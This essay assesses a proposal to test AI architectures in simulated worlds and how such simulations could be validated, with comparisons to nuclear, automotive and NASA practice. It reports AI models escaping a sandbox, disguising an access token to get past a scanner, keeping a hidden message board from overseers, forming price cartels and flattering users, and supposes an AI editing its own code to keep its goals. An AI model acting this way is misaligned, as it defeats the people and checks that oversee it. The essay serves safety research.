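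However, much of what empathy depends on has stayed the same. Babies in ancient Rome and modern Seoul grow up with people who hold them, smile at them and talk to them. They become adults of roughly the same ability as those around them, and they need other people's help all their lives. The AI in the final run might have none of this. Psychologists can't raise a child without other humans, so we can learn very little from history about what the same genome would produce under such conditions.

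A constant genome also doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. Classical Athens depended on slave labour, and Aristotle defended slavery. The Romans watched people kill each other for entertainment. Their descendants have much the same capacity for empathy but apply it to far more people. This change was for the better, but it shows that an architecture doesn't necessarily determine who receives that empathy. A tester who had seen only Roman dinner parties, where friends were generous to each other and slaves served the food, could have given the human design a high score for altruism.

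The effects of other inherited tendencies have changed more. For most of history, people's desires led them to have enough children for the population to survive. People now have the same desires, but they also have contraception, pensions and long educations, and more than half of all countries have too few births to replace their populations. Cannell says that such mismatches between genes and brains are typically rare because selection removes them. But selection takes many generations, and the final run has only one.

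He also argues that people whose empathy fails to develop aren't a counterexample, since one broken laptop doesn't prove that computers can't work. This is a fair reply if the question is whether altruism is possible. But a developer making a single system needs to know how often the design fails, and common estimates put psychopathy at about 1 percent of adults.

The worry about a different upbringing defeats the strongest form of Cannell's plan, in which high scores in simulated worlds are enough to justify an unrestricted run in ours. It doesn't show that the final system would turn out badly. A design that produced tyrants in half its simulations would still be a terrible choice, and one whose character survived many very different upbringings would be a better one. But we lack a reason to think that its character would also survive an upbringing spent learning about our world.

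### When the system finds its own hardware

Ansa's mind ran separately from the physics of her world, so she could never come across the machine that ran it. One reader in the 2023 discussion objected that the real system would discover that it is part of the physical world, and might be able to change parts of itself that its developers had assumed were fixed. Training can't discourage an agent from interfering with its own mind if the agent never encounters that mind in training.

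Cannell pointed out that people have often believed that mind and matter are separate, so even intelligent beings don't automatically realise that their minds are physical. The reader asked what would happen when an AI read their conversation and went looking for its hardware. Cannell replied that such an AI would either have grown up outside a simulation or already have left one. He thought a powerful system would easily absorb the new evidence. In any case, his main plan carries over only the architecture from the simulation, so the real system would have no false beliefs to unlearn.

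This resolves the concern about what the system believes, but the reader was also concerned about what it could do. Early in its life, a system built on Cannell's plan mainly wants power for itself, and its developers intend this to give way to concern for others. A clever young system that read about the plan could see that it would lose its current goals. It would then have a reason to prevent the change, and could try to do so if it had access to its own code. Simulated agents never have that access, so even a flawless record in simulation doesn't show whether they would use it to prevent the change.

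This gap makes the test less valuable but not useless, because developers who have noticed it can address it. They could add a spell that alters the caster's own character, let agents discover it at fifteen, and see who uses it to get rid of pity. They could also keep the real system away from its own code until it matured. The reader suggested building the agents' minds out of the physics of their world, so that researchers could study how an agent behaves when it can find and change its own brain. That would test the agents more thoroughly, but it would give up some of the savings and security that led Cannell to separate the minds from the physics.

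### Agents too weak to tell and too strong to hold

Another objection from 2023 is a dilemma. If the simulated agents fall short of AGI, their good behaviour may not last as they become more capable. AI safety researchers use the term "sharp left turn" for a feared stage at which a system's abilities extend to new situations but its alignment does not. If the agents are AGI, developers have to contain them successfully the first time. The critic concluded that Cannell had only replaced the problem of solving alignment on the first critical try with that of solving containment and deception on the first critical try.

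Cannell replied that the usual argument about AI escaping from a box assumes the AI knows it is in one. An agent unaware of the simulation can no more escape than we could if our own world were simulated. His distinction between design and knowledge also helps, because Ansa knows only a valley, whatever her architecture could become. If she got out, she would be a bright young woman who had never seen a computer, and people could probably catch her. Containment has to work the first time only if the agent could do irreversible harm outside.

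But an agent can break through a barrier without having escape as its goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the challenge's rules, which said to submit results on the public website GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted its work. Earlier models had also run into the barrier but had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records used it.

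The model was apparently trying to finish a task, and did not need to work out that it was confined. An agent in a simbox could do something similar through magic. Cannell wants agents to search hard for powerful spells, and they could mistake a fault in the simulation's software for a very powerful one. The model's case also shows that a barrier can seem sound because nothing has yet tested it hard enough.

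The other side of the dilemma is harder to answer. Yudkowsky compares testing weak systems to a Greek city whose philosophers choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves, even though the boy knows they are watching and his mind will change as he grows up. A simbox can keep an AI from knowing that it is being watched, but the AI's mind will still change as it becomes more capable. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related argument that an AI that believes a false report that it has a weapon is different from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail. An alignment method that works on AIs that people can fool still has to work on AIs that they can't fool.

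Ansa built her weapons and understood them. Developers could fool her because she was ignorant, even though she wasn't stupid. A simbox can therefore test cleverer agents than an ordinary trap can, but it still can't test an agent that is both as clever and as well informed as a real superintelligence would be. Cannell hopes to predict how such an agent would behave by measuring how altruism changes with ability and extending the trend. But if there is a sharp left turn, the trend will break at some level of ability above those measured.

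The dilemma leaves room for testing censored agents at about human level, but it rules out relying on a simbox to test a superintelligence directly, because a containment failure could be the disaster the test was supposed to prevent.

### Improvements nobody has invented

Beren Millidge raised a problem that more varied worlds can't solve. Advanced AI is dangerous partly because it might improve itself. People can't simulate the result because they don't know the improved algorithms. A novelist can write that a character became a genius, but the character's ideas will be no better than the novelist's. Similarly, developers can give a simulated world a spell that doubles an agent's intelligence only if they know how to double it.

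Cannell treats self-improvement mainly as the pursuit of empowerment, which agents in a simbox do plenty of. He also expects software improvements to run out fairly soon on any given kind of hardware. He argues that a few thousand good researchers need only some years to explore most of what a new generation of chips allows, and that even the best teams get only a few years ahead. If he is right, few big algorithmic discoveries will remain for a mature architecture until the hardware changes. But he bases this judgement on the history of computer graphics, and an AI that does research much faster than people might also design new hardware.

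Developers could simulate some kinds of improvement. A spell could secretly give an agent a larger network or more time to think, and the judges could see whether it became less kind. Developers could also let agents train apprentices more gifted than themselves. An agent that cares about the village should want its successor to care too, and should check that it does before handing over its most dangerous spells. These tests would give some evidence of how an agent treats power and succession, but neither would include an algorithm the developers didn't already have.

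The alternative is to let agents do real AI research inside the simulation. They would then need computers, which would end the censoring. If they succeeded, the developers would have a self-improving AI running on their own machines and would rely on the box to contain it.

Millidge's argument therefore shows that simulated testing doesn't cover what a system becomes after it redesigns itself. The earlier results still have some value, because the system that passed would decide how to change. If it cared about people, it would have a reason to be careful. But it might still make a mistake about its successor, because good intentions don't ensure that it can solve a problem its human makers couldn't.

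### How well tests predict use today

Developers already have some measurements of how behaviour carries over from simulation to real use, though with much lower stakes. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with each new OpenAI model to predict how often it would misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing sexual content to lying about using a tool. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the predictions used in their main analysis before looking at the real results.

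Across three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the older tests were right 54 percent of the time.

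The correlation is less impressive than it looks, since some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this guess in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially. Those cases are the most useful to a developer, who doesn't need a simulation to predict that behaviour will stay the same.

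The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its own period of use, so that the simulation differed from real use only in the surroundings. Most of the large errors remained. With a perfect copy of the surroundings, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspected that their system for generating answers differed from the one customers used, and they have since fixed this.

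A simbox would differ from reality in far more ways than that. But the model in this study handled changes in what people asked it well, which gives Cannell some support. Even predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, were useful. Their average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that 95 percent of predictions from WildChat were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the rates ranged over a factor of ten thousand.

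None of this covers the failures that matter most to Yudkowsky. The method misses very rare failures, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that predictions would still hold after a sudden change in models' capabilities.

The long-running model is an example of such a change. Its persistence gave it options that earlier models had never used, and the tests OpenAI had built for those models missed the resulting behaviour. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, and openly explained that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked actions one at a time.

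OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and the cases they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

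A simbox might have caught some of these problems earlier, since its agents live whole lives, long enough to forget a promise or wear down a barrier. OpenAI also reported that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, so test results can carry over when the tests resemble real use closely enough. But the company learned what to test from failures it had survived. Developers facing a first critical try would have to work out the right tests before any such failure had happened.

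Cannell's plan also requires a larger step than either OpenAI study measured. OpenAI tested a finished model and then observed the same model, or an improved version of it, in use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that even this step is unreliable, because behaviour in use depends on the surrounding software and the people involved as well as the model. It recommends that evaluators report the exact configuration they tested and say which claims about real use the evidence supports. A simbox tests an architecture, but the system that people eventually use would be a new, untested mind with different knowledge and surroundings. Researchers could study part of that step safely by training one small design from scratch on several very different datasets and measuring how much of its character stays the same.

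## How the simulation itself would have to be validated

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell defends simulated testing by pointing to nuclear weapons and cars. Both examples are correct, but engineers in both fields first compared their simulations with real explosions or real driving, and they still do. Validation means checking a simulation's predictions against independent real outcomes before relying on it. Cannell's plan also needs validation to establish whether its simulated tests "capture the essence and distribution of the true problem in reality", as he intends.

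### What the nuclear tests left behind

The United States stopped explosive testing of nuclear weapons in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) sets out how the agency will maintain the weapons without underground explosions. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing*, the stewardship programme combines data from the old tests with computer models and new experiments.

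George Miller, a former director of Livermore, explained how these fit together in a reply to Mark Schneider, who wants the country to resume nuclear testing. Schneider compares the present practice to putting aircraft into service without flying them. Miller (2025) describes the old tests in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* as an overall check on the models. Designers could work out how much energy a bomb had released and a few other broad facts, but they could measure very little of what happened inside it. They adjusted their programs to reproduce each test, and two tests of the same family of designs often needed different adjustments.

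A program with enough adjustable settings can match a result even if it models the cause incorrectly. From the 1960s, Livermore's calculations of real nuclear tests seemed to violate conservation of energy. Scientists took about five decades to explain the discrepancy, using better theory, better programs and new experiments. Miller reports that the programs can now match the tests of a whole category of warheads at once, often without major adjustments, although no single approach yet reproduces every test.

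The new experiments provide data that the explosions could not. At the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory, researchers measure how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses the data to validate its three-dimensional weapon simulations. To study ageing, scientists measure old explosives directly and compare aged materials with fresh ones. They use scaled experiments where they know the relevant equations hold at any size. They then compare the remaining uncertainty with the margin, which is how far the weapon is from failing.

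Miller considers this approach valid as long as any changes stay close to what the old tests covered and the margins are large enough. He says the refurbished weapons are no more new than a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet. In 1974 he joined a team that had gone further. Its bomb relied on ideas that the team's design tools could not yet handle, and it did not perform as expected. The simulation had been no help outside its proper range, and a second try rescued the project. Miller took over, and the team designed, built and successfully tested a replacement in about four months.

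Even a large collection of real outcomes may not be enough to answer a new question. In *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, warns that statistical analysis of old data collected for other purposes is difficult and risky, and wants outside experts to review such work. AI developers would have a similar problem if they tried to judge a simbox from old chatbot records, which contain few cases of an AI with power over anyone.

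### Checking a driving simulator

Regulators are cautious about simulation even for cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation provides for validated virtual test environments and for monitoring vehicles in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles already included a credibility assessment for simulators.

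A companion proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an amendment from the same month would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. For other vehicle rules, regulators are still discussing when a virtual test could replace a physical one, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026), an engineering paper comparing virtual and physical tests of driver-assistance systems, says regulators still rely mainly on tests of real vehicles.

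Suppose a car brakes for a dummy pedestrian on a dry test track and stops 1.2 metres short. Engineers rebuild the scene in the simulator, which predicts 1.4 metres. If repeated runs at several speeds give similar errors, the engineers can use the simulator for dry braking at those speeds. On a wet track, the simulator predicts that the car will stop 0.9 metres short, but the real car hits the dummy. The engineers therefore can't use the simulator for wet roads, even though it did well on dry ones.

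Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has used simulation to study questions it could not safely test on the road. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with a trained person at the wheel. Whenever that person took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation, so most of the safety record depended on the simulator, including its assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. But Waymo could check its overall judgement later by removing the safety drivers from a few cars, then from more, and counting crashes.

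Scanlon and colleagues (2021), also at Waymo, rebuilt 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had caused it. Nobody can rerun a fatal crash to confirm this result, but it is believable to the extent that the simulator has correctly predicted ordinary braking and steering, because the same physics applies in a fatal crash.

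### A warning label from NASA

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. They noted on a slide that the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the test data, so it was 640 times as large as anything in those tests. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

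NASA wrote its rules for simulations partly in response to the accident investigation. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements. Its central idea is the "domain of validation", the range of inputs for which a simulation's results agree well enough with a trusted source of comparison. The best source is the real system, but a similar system or a more detailed simulation can also serve. Engineers must validate the simulation and record its domain of validation.

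People may still use a simulation outside the range, but they must attach a warning to the results stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and what effect this might have. Decision makers must also receive an estimate of the uncertainty or a plain statement that none is available. NASA sets no minimum level of credibility, so a manager can accept a poorly validated result but must be told that it is poorly validated.

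The weapons laboratories, vehicle regulators and NASA all trust a simulation only within the range where people have checked its predictions against real outcomes. For a simbox, that range has several dimensions, including how capable the agents are, what they know, how much power they have and how their developers trained them. Ansa's valley has no such range yet, because nobody has compared any of its predictions with anything outside the simulation. A team could begin to establish one in six steps, using systems too weak to do serious harm.

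### 1. Plant known faults

The team would deliberately build some defective agents, mix them with sound ones and hide from the judges which are which. One defective agent might be generous only until it no longer needs allies, and another might care only about its own village. The simbox would fail this step if the judges passed many defective agents, or rejected so many sound ones that their verdicts were of little use.

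Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users would dislike it, and to hide this aim. For example, it had learned that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it suggested chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

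AI investigators did less well on the same model. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single AI agent found the underlying cause in 13 percent of attempts, and combining many investigations raised this to 42 percent. Another agent found seven of the ten faults researchers had planted in different models.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Extra training against confessing made the models harder to catch. Some tools that worked well by themselves gave little help when an investigating agent had to decide how to use them. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of fault tested, the way it was planted, and the whole procedure used to find it.

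A pass is much weaker evidence of soundness when the judges catch fewer defective designs. Suppose they wrongly reject 10 percent of sound designs. If they catch 90 percent of defective ones, a sound design is 9 times as likely to pass as a defective one, as in Kaur's example. If they catch only 42 percent, 58 percent of defective designs pass, and a sound design is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. The team also needs many planted faults to measure the catch rate. Even if the judges catch all of 20, they could still be missing about 14 percent of faults, by the formula for clean records.

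A simbox would make the judges' work harder in one respect, because they couldn't question an agent about its motives without revealing that they exist. They could read its recorded thoughts instead, and the 2025 result suggests that access to a model's internals is very valuable.

### 2. Reproduce failures that have already happened

Testers can plant only the faults they think of, so a good simulation should also reproduce faults that were discovered in real use. A team could check this by rerunning an existing model's training procedure in an invented world with simulated users. If the original model flattered people and the new one doesn't, the simulation is missing something important.

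That example comes from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a small trial with users. OpenAI said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A simbox like Cannell's couldn't have reproduced this, because its agents never receive anyone's ratings. The test therefore doesn't cover a final system trained partly on human approval.

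A simbox is much better suited to reproducing other failures, such as secret coordination between agents. A 2026 post on the blog of the CTO of Foretellix, which makes testing software for automated vehicles, describes a hidden message board that OpenAI's agents had run inside an internal software repository since early May. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it was there, and the agents rebuilt it by another method within days. A test with one agent could not have reproduced this, but thirty agents who live together for years might find ways to communicate in secret. Something comparable has already happened in Vending-Bench 2, where AI models run competing vending businesses for a simulated year and some have formed price cartels.

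If a team adjusts its simulation until it reproduces known failures, it should not count those results as successful tests. NASA calls such adjustment calibration and treats it separately from validation. A team with a list of twelve past failures could use six to improve the simulation and keep the other six to test it. This test is imperfect because the designers will probably have read about all twelve. Failures that happen after the team finishes the simulation provide a fairer test, but the team should state its predictions beforehand.

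### 3. Write the forecast down first

The team uses the simulation to predict how often each kind of failure will occur in real use, records the predictions, then releases the system and counts the failures. The simulation fails validation if the real rates often fall outside the predicted ranges, or if its predictions are no more accurate than assuming the rates won't change.

OpenAI did this for chatbots with its replayed conversations, where most errors were no more than about fivefold and the worst was about 21-fold. Whether this is accurate enough depends on the margin. Suppose a company will accept a fault in 100 of every 100,000 conversations, and the simulation predicts 10. The margin is a factor of 10, which can be compared with the possible error:

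margin ÷ error = 10 ÷ 5 = 2 for an error at the upper end of the usual range,

margin ÷ error = 10 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.5 for the worst error.

A value below 1 means the real rate could exceed the limit, and in the worst case here it would be 210 per 100,000. The company could still release the model if the fault were minor, but for a serious fault it would need a much lower predicted rate or a better simulation.

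A simbox has to predict something more difficult, how a different mind with the same architecture will turn out after learning about our world. A team could try this safely with small systems. It would rank ten designs by their altruism in the valley, train a small, weak version of each on ordinary real-world text, and rank those by how they treat people. Ten designs make 45 pairs. If the two rankings agree about which design is kinder in 40 pairs and disagree in 5, the agreement is

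(40 − 5) ÷ 45 = 0.78,

on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. A score near 0 would mean that the valley reveals nothing useful about minds raised on real data, and the team should stop relying on it. Nobody has yet run this comparison for a simbox. It would be a direct test of Cannell's most disputed claim, and it needs no dangerous system.

One weakness of the comparison is that a small model has no power over people, so its kindness to them may be little more than politeness. The team would need situations with real but limited stakes, such as one where the model must choose whether to admit a mistake that its user hasn't noticed.

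### 4. Predict large systems from small ones

To test the "alignment scaling theories" that Cannell hopes for, a team would measure altruism in several small versions of a design, then publish a prediction for a larger version before training it. Suppose 60, 66 and 72 percent of victors give up their power at three sizes, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the one before. Extending the straight line gives a prediction of 78 percent for the next size. A result of 77 percent would support the theory, and 55 percent would clearly contradict it.

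Developers can already predict some properties of large models from smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The company also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with no more than one thousandth of that power.

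Other abilities did not follow the trend. In one task, a model must judge whether somebody made a sensible bet, regardless of whether the bet won. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well. That surprise was welcome, but a trend in altruism could reverse from better to worse.

If the team has made several correct predictions, each for a system ten times larger than the last, it has some reason to trust its prediction for the next tenfold increase, but less reason to trust one for a system a thousand times larger. It can at least practise long predictions on systems it already has, by hiding the results from the largest systems and trying to predict them from the smallest.

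The smallest agents won't help, however. An agent that doesn't understand that its neighbours have feelings can't be kind or cruel in the relevant sense, so its scores belong to a different trend. Among the most capable agents, a sharp left turn would break the trend. A team could look for a smaller version of that break by giving one agent much less intelligent neighbours and seeing whether its altruism still follows the trend. The agent would know it was superior to them but would still be well within the developers' control.

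### 5. Map the situations

Even a simulation that predicts well can miss a failure if it never creates the situation that causes it. Chip designers and vehicle developers deal with this by measuring coverage, the share of relevant situations they have tested. The Foretellix CTO Blog post *Coverage-Driven Alignment* suggests doing the same for AI. Testers would list the features of a situation that might matter, such as what tempts the system, what role it has and how much is at stake. They would then group the possible situations into "buckets" and record how often they had tested each bucket and how often the system failed in it.

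Testing every combination is impractical. If the valley has six features with five possible values each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The post recommends starting with pairs of features and choosing the other values at random. Six features form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 375 groups. A single world covers 15 of them at once, so a careful plan can cover all 375 in 25 worlds. At Cannell's price for computing, and counting one situation per world, 25 worlds would cost up to $7.5 billion, while 15,625 would cost up to $4.7 trillion. (A real plan could do better, since Ansa met both a drought and a war in one life.)

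The map also shows where too few tests have been done to rely on a low failure rate. In an invented example from the post, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails 0.5 percent of tests, compared with 5.2 percent for an AI researcher tempted by reputation. But the testers have done only 23 percent of the planned tests for the executive, compared with 95 percent for the researcher, so they should have less confidence in the executive's lower failure rate.

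When a failure appears, testers would create many variations of the situation to see how far the problem extends. They would then fix the whole area and add any newly discovered feature to the map. The later Foretellix blog post recommends recording everything unchecked as a remaining risk, so that a gap isn't mistaken for a pass.

This step fails if important groups remain untested or if serious failures keep appearing in situations missing from the map. The second problem is harder, because full coverage includes only the features testers thought of. The post describes an AI executive that quietly fixes prices with a competitor, which nobody had thought to test for. It says the number of possible features for such a system may be unlimited, and calls this perhaps the hardest problem. Vehicle developers can watch their cars on the road and add the situations they missed. A simbox team can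 do this for a weak system, but it has no record of situations in which an AI could take over the world.

According to the post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* already uses part of this approach. Anthropic trained Claude on varied documents and stories about its principles. This cut misalignment by more than a factor of three, and the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not list every possible situation.

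The post distinguishes safety (preventing accidents) from security (defending against an opponent). Coverage works well when a mostly aligned system may go wrong in unusual situations, but less well when a capable system is already misaligned and looking for the one situation the testers missed. Failure rates then stop being useful, because an opponent can choose the worst case every time.

### 6. Compare behaviour with evidence from inside

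Nuclear designers learned from the missing energy that a program can match the overall result without modelling its causes correctly. Similarly, an agent can behave well for a reason that won't last. The team should therefore check whether the agent's internal workings support the judges' account of its motives. Suppose the judges call an agent generous, but a detector that reliably recognises the planted selfish agents also flags this one. At least one of the two, the judges or the detector, is wrong, and the team should not accept the design until it knows which.

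Researchers have had success detecting planted faults. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The researchers built a simple detector from the difference between a model's internal activity when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector ranked a prompt that would set off the bad behaviour above a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic cautioned that this might work only because of how the fault was planted, and that naturally arising deception might be less visible.

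A simbox allows a stronger check than watching the agent, because the team can pause the world, copy it and alter the agent's neural network. Suppose the agent is about to share its spell with a starving village. In the copy, the team could weaken whatever part of the network represents the thought that somebody may be watching, then let the simulation continue. If the altered agent keeps the spell to itself, the original's generosity probably depended on that thought. Hua and colleagues used a similar intervention on test-aware language models.

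The change might also damage something else in the agent's mind, so the team would need to make random changes of the same size for comparison. The team would still have to find the right part of the network, which could be difficult in a human-like agent with its own vocabulary for gods and ancestors. Planted faults can help here too, because the team can give some agents a known belief about observers and check whether it can find that belief with its tools.

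### The comparison nobody can make

Full validation would need a seventh step. The team would have to predict what an AI would do with a real chance to take over, give it that chance and see whether the prediction was right. This test would itself be a critical try. The weapons laboratories can compare their simulations with data from a thousand explosions, and carmakers have data from crashes that most people survive. AI developers can't safely collect even one case of an AI with a real chance to take over.

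On one reading, the method fails because the validated range stops short of the only case the simbox was meant to settle. NASA's engineers learned from Columbia what can happen when people rely on a program so far outside its test data. Schneider's complaint about aircraft nobody has flown, which Miller rejects for nuclear weapons, would be fair here. Passing the six steps could even do harm. Miller considers overconfidence the main risk for the weapons laboratories, and thinks a few demonstration explosions could make it worse because they would probably succeed. Similarly, a team that had watched Design F pass thousands of tests might be less careful than one that had never built a simbox.

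The other reading is that trust comes in degrees, and success on the earlier steps justifies some of it. Miller points out that, with very few exceptions, nobody tested a stockpiled weapon in anything resembling its intended use. Tests were always too few to certify a weapon from the data alone, so certification always depended on expert judgement. In 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for much stricter limits on testing. Three decades of better experiments and programs changed his mind. By the same reasoning, a simbox that had correctly predicted how small designs turn out on real data, how larger ones differ and which faults appear after release would deserve more trust than one that had not.

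The nuclear comparison supports this second reading only up to a point. A warhead obeys the same physics in a test and in a war, and it can't tell which one it is in. The designs that Miller trusts are also close to ones that people have detonated. An AI that could take over would differ from every tested system in both ability and opportunity, and it might know this. But the first reading goes too far if it treats the six steps as worthless. A simbox that missed planted faults, or ranked small designs no better than chance, shouldn't guide decisions at any level of capability, and developers could discover these failures with little effort. A simbox that passed these checks would also help a team choose between two designs, which requires less accuracy than showing that either is safe.

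Validation would depend so much on judgement that it matters who makes the judgements. The directors of the three American weapons laboratories and the head of the military's nuclear command each give the president a separate assessment every year. The directors hear from their own design teams, from internal critics whose job is to find mistakes, and from experts at a rival laboratory who have done their own calculations. AI developers could copy this arrangement by having competitors or a public agency rerun the simulations and plant faults without the original team's knowledge.

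Under NASA's rules, the results for Design F would still need a warning before anyone used them to approve the final run. The team would have to state which limit the run exceeded, by how much, and what could happen if the simulation was wrong. It could state the limit and the consequences, but it would have no measurement of how far the new system was outside the validated range.
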